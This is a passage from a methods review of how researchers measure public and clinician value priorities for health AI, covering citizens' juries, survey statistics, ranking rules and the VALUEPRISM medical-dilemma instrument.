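A demonstration is more vivid but harder to control. Participants ask different questions, and a language model can answer even the same question differently, so each person sees a slightly different product. Someone who gets a wrong answer may choose performance, while someone who gets a correct but cold answer may choose a value closer to kindness. Showing everyone the same recorded conversation would remove this variation, but participants could no longer ask about their own concerns. If they use the system freely, the team should save what each person saw and how they rated it, then check whether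 people who got poor answers chose different values.

Teaching has the most potential to change participants' answers, and the two English juries show how much effort teaching them well takes. Over five days in February 2019, 18 people in Manchester and 18 in Coventry heard expert witnesses, some neutral and some arguing for a position. A panel of three people with no stake in the outcome checked all the materials for bias. The researchers who analysed the discussions had no part in designing or running the juries.

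Jurors considered three imaginary systems. One explained its decisions fully but was less accurate than a human expert. Another was as accurate as an expert and gave a partial explanation. The third was more accurate than an expert and gave no explanation. The jurors voted on which to use in four situations.

| Situation | Full explanation, lowest accuracy | Partial explanation | No explanation, highest accuracy |
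|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donated kidneys | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Choosing job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the two health situations, 86% and 92% of jurors preferred the most accurate system. One juror compared being matched with a kidney to winning the lottery, where nobody needs to know the order in which the balls were drawn. Van der Veer and colleagues contrast these votes with a survey of 170 physicians, 88% of whom preferred explainable AI. The physicians did not have to give up any accuracy in that survey, so the difference may be due to the question as much as to who answered it. Physicians also have their own reasons to want explanations, since they may have to justify a system's advice to a patient and answer for the result.

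The votes understate the jurors' interest in explanations. Thirteen of the 36 said it was at least fairly important for someone to be given an explanation of a kidney decision, but only three voted for a system that would provide one. At least ten jurors therefore wanted an explanation but gave it up for accuracy. *Accuracy and Explainability in Artificial Intelligence* (McGrath, 2021) reanalyses the juries' findings with this sort of ambivalence in mind and argues that they might have been different with other measures and other forms of explanation.

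The choice of witnesses is a more serious problem. For the health situations, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity. For the other two, they heard from people who would use the systems, such as recruitment staff, but not from a rejected applicant or a defendant. A patient who needs a transplant is a powerful advocate for the most accurate match. The researchers acknowledge that the difference in witnesses may have affected how jurors weighed accuracy against explanation, so it could account for part of the gap between health and criminal justice.

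Discussion can also make a group's views converge. On the question of job applicants, the Manchester jurors split equally among the three systems, while 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors chose the middle one, although both juries had the same materials, witnesses and facilitators. Chance may explain some of the difference. But people who have talked for several days no longer answer independently, so 18 of their votes are weaker evidence about the public than 18 votes from strangers.

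A short lesson, like a long one, can assume that greater accuracy means less explainability. In the survey experiments in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, participants read definitions of accuracy and explainability. In one experiment they were also told that a more accurate AI is often less explainable, and they answered comprehension questions. People again tended to put accuracy first. The agreement with the juries is encouraging, but participants in both cases had been told that they must give up some of one to get more of the other. Van der Veer and colleagues point out that this choice is sometimes unnecessary, because a simple, explainable model can be about as accurate as a complex one.

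### Informed answers and primed answers

A lecture can inform participants by teaching them facts they would want to take into account. The same lecture can also prime them by leaving one consideration fresh in their minds, so that they give it more weight than they would a week later. For example, a participant who hears that language models repeat racial bias has learned something true and relevant. But if the lecture doesn't mention that a chatbot may also invent the dose of a medicine, she may choose inclusiveness over safety because she has heard about only one of the two dangers.

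Researchers can measure how talks affect participants' choices by randomly assigning half of them to choose their values before the talks and half after. If 35% of the first group and 50% of the second choose inclusiveness in a workshop of 200 people, the talks raised support for it by an estimated 15 percentage points, though some of the difference could be due to chance. Asking everyone again a month later would show how much of the increase lasted. If it disappeared, the talks had probably only primed people to choose inclusiveness, though participants might also have forgotten the facts they learned.

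Another method, which takes fewer resources, is to collect individual answers before any discussion. *Patient- and Caregiver-Informed Considerations for the Design and Implementation* describes a study in which nine people rated the importance of seven proposals for AI that supports clinical decisions before talking in small groups. Eight of the nine gave the highest possible rating to a proposal for standards to make AI transparent, safe and secure. The group discussion can't have influenced these ratings because it came afterward.

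Whether to use answers from informed or uninformed participants depends on the decision. A hospital that wants to know how patients will react to a chatbot next month should ask people who know as little about it as those patients will. If the hospital is deciding how long to store conversations, which most patients will never think about, the views of people who have heard the arguments are more useful. The teaching materials for that group should cover the main risks and benefits about equally, and someone who disagrees with the organisers should read them before the participants do.

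### How survey results age

The participants in the maternal health study chose their values in 2023, after trying GPT-3.5. Health AI has changed a lot since then. In October 2026, Microsoft researchers published a study of MAI-DxO in *Science*. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), the system uses a simulated panel of medical experts to choose questions for the patient and tests to order, and it revises its possible diagnoses as results arrive.

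EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that Microsoft's MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 difficult cases from a medical journal. Physicians correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. The cases were simulated and the physicians worked alone rather than in specialist teams, so the scores don't show that patients would do better. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at a Boston hospital. KFF's *AI in Health Care Moves Toward More Autonomous Roles* (2026) reports that US health agencies are testing AI in care that physicians usually provide.

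Better systems could change people's choices in either direction. A woman who picked performance in 2023 because the chatbot seemed unreliable might now take accuracy for granted and pick human autonomy instead. Another might value accuracy more than before, because she now expects software to diagnose her as well as answer questions. The 2023 results can't show which reaction is more common.

The trade-offs have also changed since 2019, when the jurors had to choose between an accurate system that gave no explanation and a less accurate one that did. A modern language model can be accurate and also explain its advice fluently, but the explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer. Jurors today might reasonably ask to choose between accurate explanations and merely convincing ones, a choice the 2019 jurors did not have.

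People have also gained experience with modern language models since the maternal health study, when these were new to many participants. Buhr and colleagues found that by late 2025, 59% of the patients they surveyed used one, and 33% used one for health information. In the United States, KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, reported in June that 29% of adults use AI chatbots for health information at least monthly. An earlier KFF poll (2026) found that many do so because of the cost of care and difficulty in getting it. NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* reports that use grew most over a year among first-time users and adults aged 45 and over. Yam (2026) reports in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* that nearly all Americans who use chatbots for health find the information helpful.

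As more people use chatbots, a survey's overall result can change even if users and non-users each answer as they did before. Suppose 40% of users and 60% of non-users choose privacy. If a fifth of the population uses chatbots, 56% of people choose privacy overall. If three-fifths use them, 48% do. A team that doesn't ask participants whether they use chatbots might wrongly conclude that both groups had become less concerned about privacy.

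*Patients' Perspectives on Applications of AI and Personalized Medicine*, a 2026 survey of European heart patients, cites research which found that public views of AI in healthcare became more critical between 2022 and 2024, so more experience has not simply made people more favourable. The paper suggests that before ChatGPT many people found AI too abstract to have a definite opinion about. If so, some older answers are closer to guesses than to earlier versions of today's opinions.

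Events outside technology can also change answers. Jakesch and colleagues presented their results in June 2022, the month the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion. Their participants had chosen their values before that decision, which gave many American women a new reason to worry about who can see records of a pregnancy.

Recent polls also raise concerns that the older list covers poorly. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Kikuchi, 2026) reports a survey in which 72% of US adults said it was extremely or very important that a healthcare provider tell them if AI is involved in their care. Respondents rated importance rather than choosing five values, and the question was about disclosure rather than understanding. The list defines transparency as decisions that people can understand, so a hospital could meet that definition without telling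 patients which decisions involved AI.

A team that wants to reuse an old result should therefore check the report for when people answered, which system they had in mind, and how much they had used similar systems. If the result will influence a real decision, the team should repeat the exercise, keeping the original wording for most items so that any change is easier to interpret. If the original chatbot no longer exists, the team could show saved replies from it to a random half of the new participants and replies from its replacement to the other half. A difference between the two halves' answers would show how much the demonstration matters. If both halves answer alike but differ from the 2023 participants, the cause is more likely to be a change in the public or a different kind of sample.

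## Counting the choices and stating their uncertainty

The main chart in the maternal health study has a vertical axis labelled "percent" that stops at about 17.5. A bar of that height means that nearly nine in ten people chose the value, but someone who read the label literally would think that even the most popular value attracted fewer than one participant in five.

### Two kinds of percentage

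Everyone ticked five values, and the bars must show each value's share of all the ticks in a cohort. If they showed the percentage of people who chose each value, a cohort's twelve bars would add up to 500, but twelve bars of 17.5 would add up to only 210. Multiplying a value's share by five gives the percentage of respondents who chose it, so a bar of 17.5 means 87.5% of respondents, and a bar of 20, the highest possible, means everyone.

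This check is worth doing on any such chart because labels can be misleading. In the appendix, Antoniak and colleagues also label an axis "percent" though it runs from 0 to 0.4, where 0.4 must mean 40%.

Mixing up shares of respondents with shares of ticks can create large differences that don't exist. Jakesch and colleagues report shares of respondents, so their 76% for safety would be 15.2% on the maternal health chart, which shows shares of ticks. This conversion assumes that everyone ticked exactly five values. If five people in a cohort of thirty ticked only four, there would be 145 ticks instead of 150, and a value that half the cohort chose would convert to 51.7% of respondents instead of 50%.

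If respondents ticked values at random, 41.7% of them would choose each value, and every bar would be at about 8.3. A line across the chart at that height would show readers which values were chosen more often than chance. In a cohort of thirty, one person's tick moves a bar by about 0.67.

### What thirty people can show

Another thirty people recruited in the same way would give somewhat different counts. The usual margin of error for a share p among n people is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). If half of thirty people chose a value, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5/30), or about 18 percentage points either way, so the share in the wider population could plausibly be anywhere from 32% to 68%. Setting n to the 150 ticks (five per person) would give a margin of 8 points, which is much too small because each person can tick a given value only once.

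This formula works badly when very few or nearly all people choose a value. If two people in thirty choose inclusiveness, it gives a range from −2% to 16%. CDC's *Reliability of Estimates*, a guide to American health survey data, warns that these intervals can have impossible limits and are often too narrow. The Clopper-Pearson method, which uses the exact probability of each possible count, gives 1% to 22%. This table uses that method for a cohort of thirty.

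| People who chose the value | Share of respondents | Height on the chart | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 83% | 16.7 | 65% to 94% |
| 20 | 67% | 13.3 | 47% to 83% |
| 15 | 50% | 10.0 | 31% to 69% |
| 10 | 33% | 6.7 | 17% to 53% |
| 5 | 17% | 3.3 | 6% to 35% |
| 2 | 7% | 1.3 | 1% to 22% |

A 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true share in about 95 of 100 repeated samples. The CDC's National Center for Health Statistics withholds a percentage from its own reports if it is based on fewer than 30 people or if its interval is at least 30 percentage points wide. It also withholds most small percentages whose intervals are wide relative to the percentage. Under these rules, researchers with a cohort of 30 could report a value only if at least 25 people chose it. Other researchers don't have to follow these rules, and it would be a pity to hide most of the results of a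 small exploratory study, but they should be published with their intervals.

The order of the bars within one cohort is uncertain too. Suppose 21 of thirty people choose privacy and 17 choose performance, including 12 who choose both. Only the nine who choose privacy alone and the five who choose performance alone help show which value is more popular. If both values were equally popular, a split at least this uneven would happen about 42% of the time, so the taller bar is weak evidence that privacy is more popular.

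*Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data* (Bazylik, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) turns comparisons like this into a range of ranks. The method tests every pair of items, corrects for the number of tests, and counts the clear results. If three of the twelve values are clearly ahead of dignity and two are clearly behind it, dignity's rank is between 4 and 10. In the paper's own example, an Australian election survey, one method placed the Greens fourth in Greater Melbourne, while another allowed any rank from third to seventh.

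The more precise of these methods assumes that each person chooses one item, so it does not suit a choose-five task. The more general approach, which the R software package *csranks* (2024) also covers, needs only reliable intervals for the differences between items. Researchers can get these by bootstrapping. They draw thirty people at random from the thirty respondents, with repeats allowed, keep each person's five choices together, recount, and repeat the process thousands of times. Bazylik and colleagues found that recording each value's rank in every redraw, instead of using these intervals, performs poorly when items are nearly tied, as values in the middle of a chart often are. They also warn that bootstrapping can be unreliable with small samples or rarely chosen items.

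### Comparing cohorts

Both cohorts in a comparison have sampling error, so the margin of error for a difference is wider than for a single cohort. For two cohorts of thirty in which about half choose a value, it is 1.96 × √(0.25/30 + 0.25/30), or about 25 percentage points. That is 5 on the chart's scale, more than a quarter of the axis's height. About eight more people in one cohort than in the other would have to choose the value for the difference to exceed this margin.

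Real differences smaller than that could matter a great deal to patients. Suppose 50% of all healthcare workers and 70% of all women who recently gave birth would choose human autonomy. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs the following number of people in each group:

(1.96 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4) + 0.84 × √(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3))² / 0.2² ≈ 93

Here 0.6 is the average of the two shares and 0.2 is the difference between them. With thirty people in each group, the chance of detecting that difference is about 35%. Detecting a difference between 50% and 60% takes nearly 390 people per group. The general survey kept 516 members of the public and 140 practitioners, so it could detect differences of around 10 points between the two groups.

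Small studies also exaggerate the differences they detect. If the true difference is 20 points but only differences above 25 count as statistically clear, every clear result in that direction is too large. A team that plans around a large gap between two small cohorts should expect a smaller gap if it repeats the survey.

Testing more values also makes false positives more likely. Comparing three cohorts in pairs on twelve values takes 36 tests. Even if the cohorts did not differ, testing at the 5% level would produce about 1.8 false positives on average (36 × 0.05). The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by 36. The difference needed for significance between two cohorts of thirty then rises from 25 percentage points to about 41, or from eight people to about twelve or thirteen.

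The seven values that Antoniak and colleagues highlight involve 14 of the 36 comparisons. That is many more than the 1.8 expected to be significant by chance at the 5% level, but they report no significance tests, so we can't tell how many of the 14 would be significant. The result is best read as a description of these 99 people and a source of hypotheses about others.

A single overall test would be more useful than 36 separate ones. In a permutation test, a researcher with the individual answers shuffles the cohort labels among the participants and measures how much the shuffled cohorts differ. Each person's five ticks stay together, which accounts for the fact that ticking one value leaves fewer ticks for the others. If only 1% of 10,000 shuffles produce differences as large as the real ones, chance is a poor explanation. The test doesn't show why the cohorts differed.

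### What the margin of error leaves out

These formulas assume that people answer independently, but workshop participants who talked in the same room may have given more similar answers. Survey researchers describe this with the design effect, the factor by which grouping increases the variance of an estimate. For groups of equal size, it is roughly 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of people per group and r is the correlation between answers within a group.

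With 39 respondents in eight rooms, the average number per room, m, is about 4.9. If r, the correlation between answers from the same room, were 0.1, a modest value invented for illustration, the design effect would be about 1.4, and the 39 answers would carry as much information as 28 independent ones. This correction accounts only for similarity within rooms. All 39 people also attended the same workshop, and estimating how much the choices would vary between workshops would require holding more of them.

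Missing answers can make a survey result much less certain. The AAMC Center for Health Justice counted 236 people in the workshop, but only 39 answered the survey. Suppose 20 of the 39, or 51%, chose inclusiveness. The share for the whole workshop would be 8% if none of the other 197 people would have chosen it, and 92% if all of them would have. Both extremes are unlikely, but the usual margin of error of about 16 points assumes that the 39 were a random sample, when in fact they decided for themselves whether to answer.

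### Values that people chose together

Counts for single values don't show which values the same people chose. In their table of pairs, which gives each cohort's five highest and five lowest scores, Antoniak and colleagues measure this with pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

PMI = log [share who chose both / (share who chose the first × share who chose the second)]

Suppose 12 of 30 people choose dignity and 12 choose fairness. If the two choices were unrelated, we would expect 40% of 40% of the cohort, or 4.8 people, to choose both. The PMI is the logarithm of the actual number divided by this expected number, so it is zero when the two are equal. If eight people chose both, the PMI would be log(8/4.8), or 0.51 with natural logarithms. If three did, it would be −0.47.

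A limit of five choices makes scores negative even when people tick at random, so a negative score doesn't by itself show that people see two values as rivals. Someone who ticks five of the twelve values at random has a 5/12 chance of ticking any particular one. That leaves four ticks for the other eleven values, so the chance of ticking both members of a pair is 5/12 × 4/11, or 20/132. If the choices were unrelated, it would be 5/12 × 5/12, or 25/144. The expected score is therefore about ln[(20/132)/(25/144)], which is −0.14, or −0.20 with logarithms to base 2. Antoniak and colleagues don't say which base they used.

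When people tick at random, the same limit gives any two values a correlation of −1/11, as in the full rankings that Hino and Imai discuss.

The baseline of −0.14 assumes that all the values were equally popular, but they weren't. If 80% of a cohort choose safety, the average participant gives 4.2 ticks to the other eleven values, while someone who chose safety has 4 left, only 5% fewer. If 20% choose solidarity, the average participant gives 4.8 ticks to the other values, and someone who chose solidarity again has 4 left, 17% fewer. In natural logarithms, the typical score is about −0.05 for pairs that include safety and −0.18 for pairs that include solidarity. Unpopular values will therefore tend to seem to conflict more with the others, whatever people think of them.

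Seven of the fifteen lowest scores in the study's table are between −0.16 and −0.22, which is about what random ticking would produce. Healthcare workers' score of −0.22 for inclusiveness and privacy is one of them. The more extreme scores are further from the baseline, such as −0.58 for inclusiveness and transparency among birthing people, or 0.57 for human autonomy and social good in the same cohort. They could reflect real patterns, but very few people are behind each one. In the example of dignity and fairness, four people choosing both gives −0.18 and three people gives −0.47, which is lower than all but two of the scores in the table. Twelve values also make 66 pairs, and a table of the highest and lowest scores picks out the pairs that chance has affected most. (Leaving out values with fewer than five selections removed some of the least stable scores.)

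Some pairs of values have a positive score in one cohort and a negative score in another. Performance and safety score 0.22 in the workshop and −0.21 among healthcare workers. Any explanation, such as that clinicians see accuracy as part of safety and don't want to use two ticks on it, should wait for a permutation test of the pairs in the released answers. The test should keep five ticks per person and the popularity of each value the same.

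The table's caption is also misleading. According to the caption, higher scores mean that more participants selected both values, but PMI adjusts for how popular each value is. If 24 of 30 people choose safety, 24 choose privacy and 20 choose both, the score is only 0.04. If 6 of the 30 choose dignity, 6 choose solidarity and 3 choose both, the score is 0.92. A table of pairs should therefore give the number of people who chose both values beside each score.

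In their first draft, Antoniak and colleagues used charts of which values people chose together to judge how far the members of a cohort agreed. The average number of values that two participants have in common measures this more directly. It is 5 if everybody makes the same choices, about 2.1 if everybody chooses at random, and about 2.7 if 80% choose each of three values and the remaining choices are spread evenly. This average depends only on how many people chose each value, so it can be calculated from the main chart. Agreement is higher in a cohort whose chart has a few tall bars and many short ones than in a cohort whose bars are level.

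### How the counting rule can change the winner

When people rank values, different rules for combining their rankings can produce different winners from the same answers. Suppose a group ranks five values. Half put A first and half put A last, everyone puts B second, and C, D and E share the remaining places equally.

| Rule | A | B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of first places | 50% | 0% | A |
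| Share of places in the top two | 50% | 100% | B |
| Mean rank (lower is better) | 3 | 2 | B |
| Mean reciprocal rank (higher is better) | 0.6 | 0.5 | A |

The reciprocal of a rank is 1 divided by the rank, so first place is worth 1, second 0.5 and fifth 0.2. A's average is (1 + 0.2)/2, or 0.6. This method gives much more weight to first places, since moving from second to first adds 0.5 and moving from fifth to fourth adds only 0.05, whereas mean rank counts every step equally. The first two rows also show that, in a selection task, A would win if people could choose one value and B would win if they could choose two.

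In the Welsh survey, Pruski and colleagues chart the ten ethical principles on an axis they describe as "the reciprocal of the rank". That could mean the average of the reciprocals, which puts A ahead in the example, or the reciprocal of the average rank, which puts B ahead (0.5 to A's 0.33). They don't say which, so a reader can't tell whether beneficence came first because many people ranked it first or because most people ranked it fairly high.

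The Borda count gives each value points for its place in a person's ranking. With five values, first place earns 4 points, second 3, and so on down to 0. A averages 2 points and B averages 3. When everyone ranks the whole list, the Borda count gives the same order as the mean rank.

The Borda count's weakness is that the result between two values can depend on where people rank other values. Suppose half the group prefers A to B and half prefers B to A, so the two tie head to head. B can still win if the half that prefers it ranks C, D and E between B and A and the other half does not. Without those three, A and B would have equal Borda scores. Several overlapping items about equity could similarly change how safety and privacy rank against each other.

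The Plackett-Luce model estimates a strength for each value. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the chance of choosing a value next is its strength divided by the total strength of the values still available. Suppose safety has a strength of 5, privacy 3 and performance 2. Safety comes first with probability 5/10. Privacy then comes second with probability 3/5, so the chance of the order safety, privacy, performance is 0.3. Software finds the strengths that make the observed rankings most probable and can calculate a margin of error for each strength.

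These strengths show more clearly than mean ranks how far apart the values are for the group, and the model can use incomplete rankings such as a top three. In principle, it can also use five unordered ticks by adding up the probabilities of the 120 orders in which someone could have chosen them. But the basic model uses one set of strengths for everybody, so it would fit the example badly, because half the group loves A and half puts it last. Fitting the model separately to groups that might disagree, such as supporters and sceptics of AI, partly solves this problem.

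No rule for combining rankings is right for every purpose. A hospital looking for a priority that nearly everyone can accept has reason to prefer B. If it wants to know what its patients feel most strongly about, it should look at A and find out who ranked it first and who ranked it last. It is best to publish how many people gave each value each rank, so that readers can apply another rule. If different rules produce different winners, the hospital should report that the ranking has no clear winner.

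Pruski and colleagues ran no significance tests on their rankings because one person's ranks are not independent of each other. That is a good reason to avoid tests that treat each rank as a separate observation, but other tests may be valid. Different people's rankings can still be independent, so researchers can bootstrap or shuffle people while keeping each person's ranks together, as with the five ticks.

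### What to publish

One table of counts in the paper would remove most of the uncertainty about the maternal health chart, though a full report of a value-selection exercise needs a little more.

| What to publish | What readers can do with it |
|---|---|
| The number of people who chose each value, for each cohort, and the cohort's size | Calculate either kind of percentage and any margin of error |
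| The number of people invited, starting, finishing and removed, with reasons | Judge how much the missing answers could matter |
| The exact question, the list, the definitions and whether the order was random | Repeat the exercise |
| Every comparison made, and which ones the team planned in advance | Estimate how many differences are false positives |
| For rankings, the number of people who gave each value each rank, and the rule used to combine them | Check whether another rule changes the winner |
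| For pairs of values, the number of people who chose both, the formula and the base of the logarithm | Compare the scores with chance |
| Individual answers, with discussion groups marked if privacy allows | Run permutation tests and allow for grouping |

The Welsh team followed CHERRIES, a standard checklist for reporting online surveys. This is a good starting point, but a general checklist does not cover details such as the base of a logarithm. Some information also has to be collected while the survey is running. The Welsh survey software did not record visits or unfinished questionnaires, so nobody can now work out how many people gave up.

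Publishing small counts can conflict with privacy. Under the Arkansas Department of Health's *Small Numbers Standards* (2025), staff should withhold counts from 1 to 9, with some exceptions, along with percentages based on them. In a cohort of thirty, this would hide every value that fewer than a third of the people chose. If only one count were hidden, a reader could recover it by subtracting the others from the total of 150 ticks. The rule seems too strict for a question about values, because knowing that four unnamed people out of thirty chose solidarity reveals very little about any of them.

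Individual answers are riskier, even without names. There are 792 possible sets of five values, so if thirty people chose at random, most of their sets would be unique. Someone who remembered which five values a colleague had argued for in a discussion might find her row in the data and see how much she trusts her doctors. Removing the workshop participants' demographic details, as Antoniak and colleagues did, removes only part of this risk. It also prevents other researchers from checking whether, for example, Black and white participants made different choices.

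A team could instead release two files that nobody can link, one with each person's cohort and five ticks, and the other with the background answers in a different random order. The first file is enough for the counts, the pairs and a permutation test of the cohorts. The team could run the comparisons by race, age or trust internally and publish results only for groups large enough to protect the people in them.

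## Checking a ranking against conflicts, decisions and open discussion

Someone who picks privacy from a list of values may give it up when a system can't be both private and accurate. Researchers can check for this by describing systems in which values conflict. People may also make decisions that fit priorities other than the ones they picked, so researchers can work out their priorities from those decisions. Letting people talk freely can show whether they care most about something the list leaves out.

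### The same values in four situations

After choosing five values for AI in general, participants in the 2022 survey by Jakesch and colleagues read about four specific systems. A clinic's system scanned medical records to predict a disease, and thousands of treatment plans changed automatically as a result. A bank's system rejected loan applications, a marketing company's system chose advertisements, and a streaming company's system recommended films. Each person rated seven of the twelve values, each in only one situation, so comparing a value's ratings between situations means comparing different people.

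People rated the values highest for the clinic and lowest for the streaming company, but some ratings changed more than others. Fairness and accountability were each rated 0.18 lower for the streaming company than for the bank, about seven-tenths of a step on the five-point scale, while privacy was only 0.08 lower. The rating for autonomy rose most in the medical setting and was 0.10 higher for the clinic than for the bank. A hospital that takes its priorities from a survey about AI in general may therefore underestimate how much its patients care about autonomy.

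Participants also answered five conflict questions. One was whether developers should prioritise privacy or performance, given that minimising the collection of sensitive data might make predictions less accurate.

| Conflict | What most people put first | How answers for the clinic differed from those for the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy or performance | Privacy | Smaller lead for privacy |
| Privacy or fairness | Privacy | Larger lead for privacy |
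| Safety or autonomy | Safety | No clear difference |
| Safety or transparency | Safety | Larger lead for safety |
| Fairness or performance | The public split almost evenly | Performance came first for the clinic, fairness for the bank |

The result of the last conflict doesn't match that of the selection task. More than 60% of the public had chosen performance as one of their five values, and fairness was not in the top four, which would suggest an easy win for performance, but the public sample split evenly. That even split also hides a difference between situations. Across all three samples, people put performance first for the clinic and the film recommendations, and fairness first for the bank and the advertisements.

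The researchers chose the clinic and the bank as the two high-stakes cases, so the size of the stakes can't explain the pattern. Perhaps people see a wrong diagnosis as a danger to everyone, and a refused loan as a familiar kind of discrimination. A pregnancy chatbot is like the clinic's system when it explains a symptom, and more like the bank's when it decides which women get a call back from a nurse.

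People may also rate a value higher without being more willing to put it first in a conflict. They rated autonomy higher for the clinic than for the bank, but were no more willing to put it ahead of safety. Black respondents were more likely than white respondents to put safety ahead of autonomy, while people who reported experiences of discrimination were less likely to do so. Many Black mothers belong to both groups, so a team designing for them can't predict their answer from either result alone.

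The conflict questions leave out how much of one value people would lose to protect the other, which is a serious weakness. A woman might accept one extra missed complication in 10,000 pregnancies to keep her records private, but not one in 100. Both rates fit the statement that predictions may become "less accurate". One version of the question asks about making predictions "possibly accurate", presumably a slip for "as accurate as possible". The results for crowdworkers are unclear because the text describes them as less likely than the public to prioritise performance over fairness, but the regression table shows the opposite.

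Jakesch and colleagues chose pairs of values that earlier literature had described as conflicting. This made their questions realistic, but none covered solidarity, dignity, inclusiveness, social good or sustainability, which they also left out of the ratings. Solidarity and sustainability came last in the maternal health study, so their low ranks most need checking, but the conflict questions did not test them.

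The Welsh survey by Pruski and colleagues included a conflict closer to everyday care, between more input from health professionals and a faster, more automated process. Most respondents preferred more human input, including all 31 opponents of healthcare AI. This fits autonomy's high rank in the same survey, though the question didn't measure how long people would wait for that input.

### Inferring priorities from 50 medical decisions

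Conflict questions still name the values, so people may choose the one that sounds better. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by asking only for medical decisions. Its instrument, VALUEPRISM, presents 50 difficult cases, each with two reasonable recommendations, and uses the answers to estimate how much weight someone gives to four values: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (acting in the patient's interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (treating people equitably). These come from principlism, a widely used approach to medical ethics that deliberately doesn't rank them.

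One case concerns a baby born at 25 weeks with severe bleeding in the brain. She might survive intensive care, but possibly with serious disability, and her parents want treatment to continue. The physician has to choose whether to keep her on the ventilator or remove it and provide comfort care. Hospital policy and the law allow either.

A language model drafted the cases from examples in the medical literature. Physicians reviewed 110 of the drafts and rejected 60, often because the answer depended on medical evidence more than on values, or because the dilemma seemed contrived. They edited 24 of the 50 cases they kept. Each recommendation has a tag for each value, recording whether it promotes the value (+1), violates it (−1) or does neither (0). People who answer the cases never see the tags.

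For each value, the researchers subtract the second recommendation's tag from the first's. The difference, Δ, runs from −2 to 2. They then fit this model to a person's 50 decisions:

log [p / (1 − p)] = w_A Δ_A + w_B Δ_B + w_N Δ_N + w_J Δ_J

p is the probability of choosing the first recommendation, and the letters stand for autonomy, beneficence, nonmaleficence and justice. Each w is the weight the person gives to a value. Software finds the four weights that best fit all the decisions. In words, a person is more likely to choose a recommendation the more it serves the values they weight heavily.

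Suppose a pregnant woman declines an induction that would lower the risk to her baby. The first recommendation is to respect her decision and keep monitoring, which promotes autonomy but violates nonmaleficence. The second is to press her to accept, which violates autonomy but promotes beneficence and nonmaleficence. The differences are 2 for autonomy, −1 for beneficence, −2 for nonmaleficence and 0 for justice. If a physician's weights are 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 in that order, the right-hand side is 1.2 − 0.4 − 0.4 + 0, or 0.4. This gives about a 60% chance that the physician recommends respecting her decision.

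A second formula turns the weights into shares that add up to 100%:

share of a value = exp(w / 0.262) / the sum of exp(w / 0.262) over all four values

The researchers chose 0.262 because it best recovered the known priorities of 500 simulated decision-makers. In the example, the shares are about 55% for autonomy, 25% for beneficence, 12% for nonmaleficence and 8% for justice. These are not percentages of decisions, since autonomy's share is more than twice that of beneficence even though its weight is only one and a half times as large. The shares are also purely relative, so adding the same amount to all four weights leaves them unchanged.

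Between January and June 2026, 25 physicians in the United States answered all 50 cases. They often disagreed, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.244, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. In 24 cases, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same recommendation. Their combined decisions gave autonomy a share of 43.7%, beneficence 28.6%, nonmaleficence 14.8% and justice 12.9%. But autonomy's share was 81% for one physician and 17% for another, so the combined figures describe few of them well.

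For 11 of the 25 physicians, a statistical test ruled out equal weights for the four values. Chance alone would produce about one such result. The other 14 may still have had clear priorities, because 50 decisions are not many for estimating four weights. Each physician answered each case only once, so some of the disagreement may come from physicians who would have answered differently on another day. Repeating a few cases would show how much.

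The tags are a bigger problem, because even physicians who knew the project well often disagreed about which values a decision served. Eight physicians who had helped to build or approve the cases, but were not on the panel of 25, tagged them again without seeing the original tags. On average, two of them agreed on 59% of the tags. Most disagreements were about whether a recommendation affected a value at all, and only 17% were between "promotes" and "violates". Patients who have to match a chatbot's failure to "fairness" or "solidarity" face a similar difficulty with less training.

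The new tags changed some of the results. Chandak and colleagues had also given the cases to 12 language models. With the new tags, only two models kept the same order for all four values, and six kept the same top value. The set of models closest to the physicians changed much less. VALUEPRISM is therefore better at comparing decision-makers than at establishing anyone's exact ranking of the values.

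The models, tested in January 2026, nearly always gave the same answer when a case was repeated, even when the case divided the physicians. Four of them were further from the physicians' combined priorities than 95% of the individual physicians were, and all four gave autonomy much less weight than the physicians did. When the researchers tested a newer OpenAI model in July, its usual recommendation differed from its predecessor's in six of the 50 cases, so these results apply only to the versions tested.

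Chandak and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Hermann and colleagues as evidence that the priorities physicians state differ from those in their clinical decisions. If so, a hospital can't assume that the values its doctors select predict what they will do. VALUEPRISM reports the panel's decisions but no ranking of the four values by the same people, so it doesn't measure this gap. One ranking question at the end of the survey would allow the comparison.

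The method has other limits for software designers. The panel was a convenience sample, recruited mainly through academic medical centres, and each member gave about an hour unpaid. The cases rule out compromises, while a real doctor could ask more questions, consult a colleague or negotiate with the family. The model also gives each person one set of weights for every case, from psychiatry to organ transplants, though the 2022 survey found that priorities change with the situation. And because the decisions are about treating patients, they don't show what physicians would want from software, such as how long a chatbot should keep its conversations. To learn that, researchers would need cases about software, with patients as well as physicians making the choices.

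### What people raise when nobody gives them a list

Both of these checks still use values that researchers chose. In the maternal health study, Antoniak and colleagues also asked open questions. They grouped people's discussion remarks, written comments and chatbot questions into themes, and developed nine principles from those themes. The last column shows the closest match to each principle among the survey's twelve values.

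| Principle | What could go wrong | Closest value on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Be aware of power within the care team | Software replaces or weakens doulas and midwives | None |
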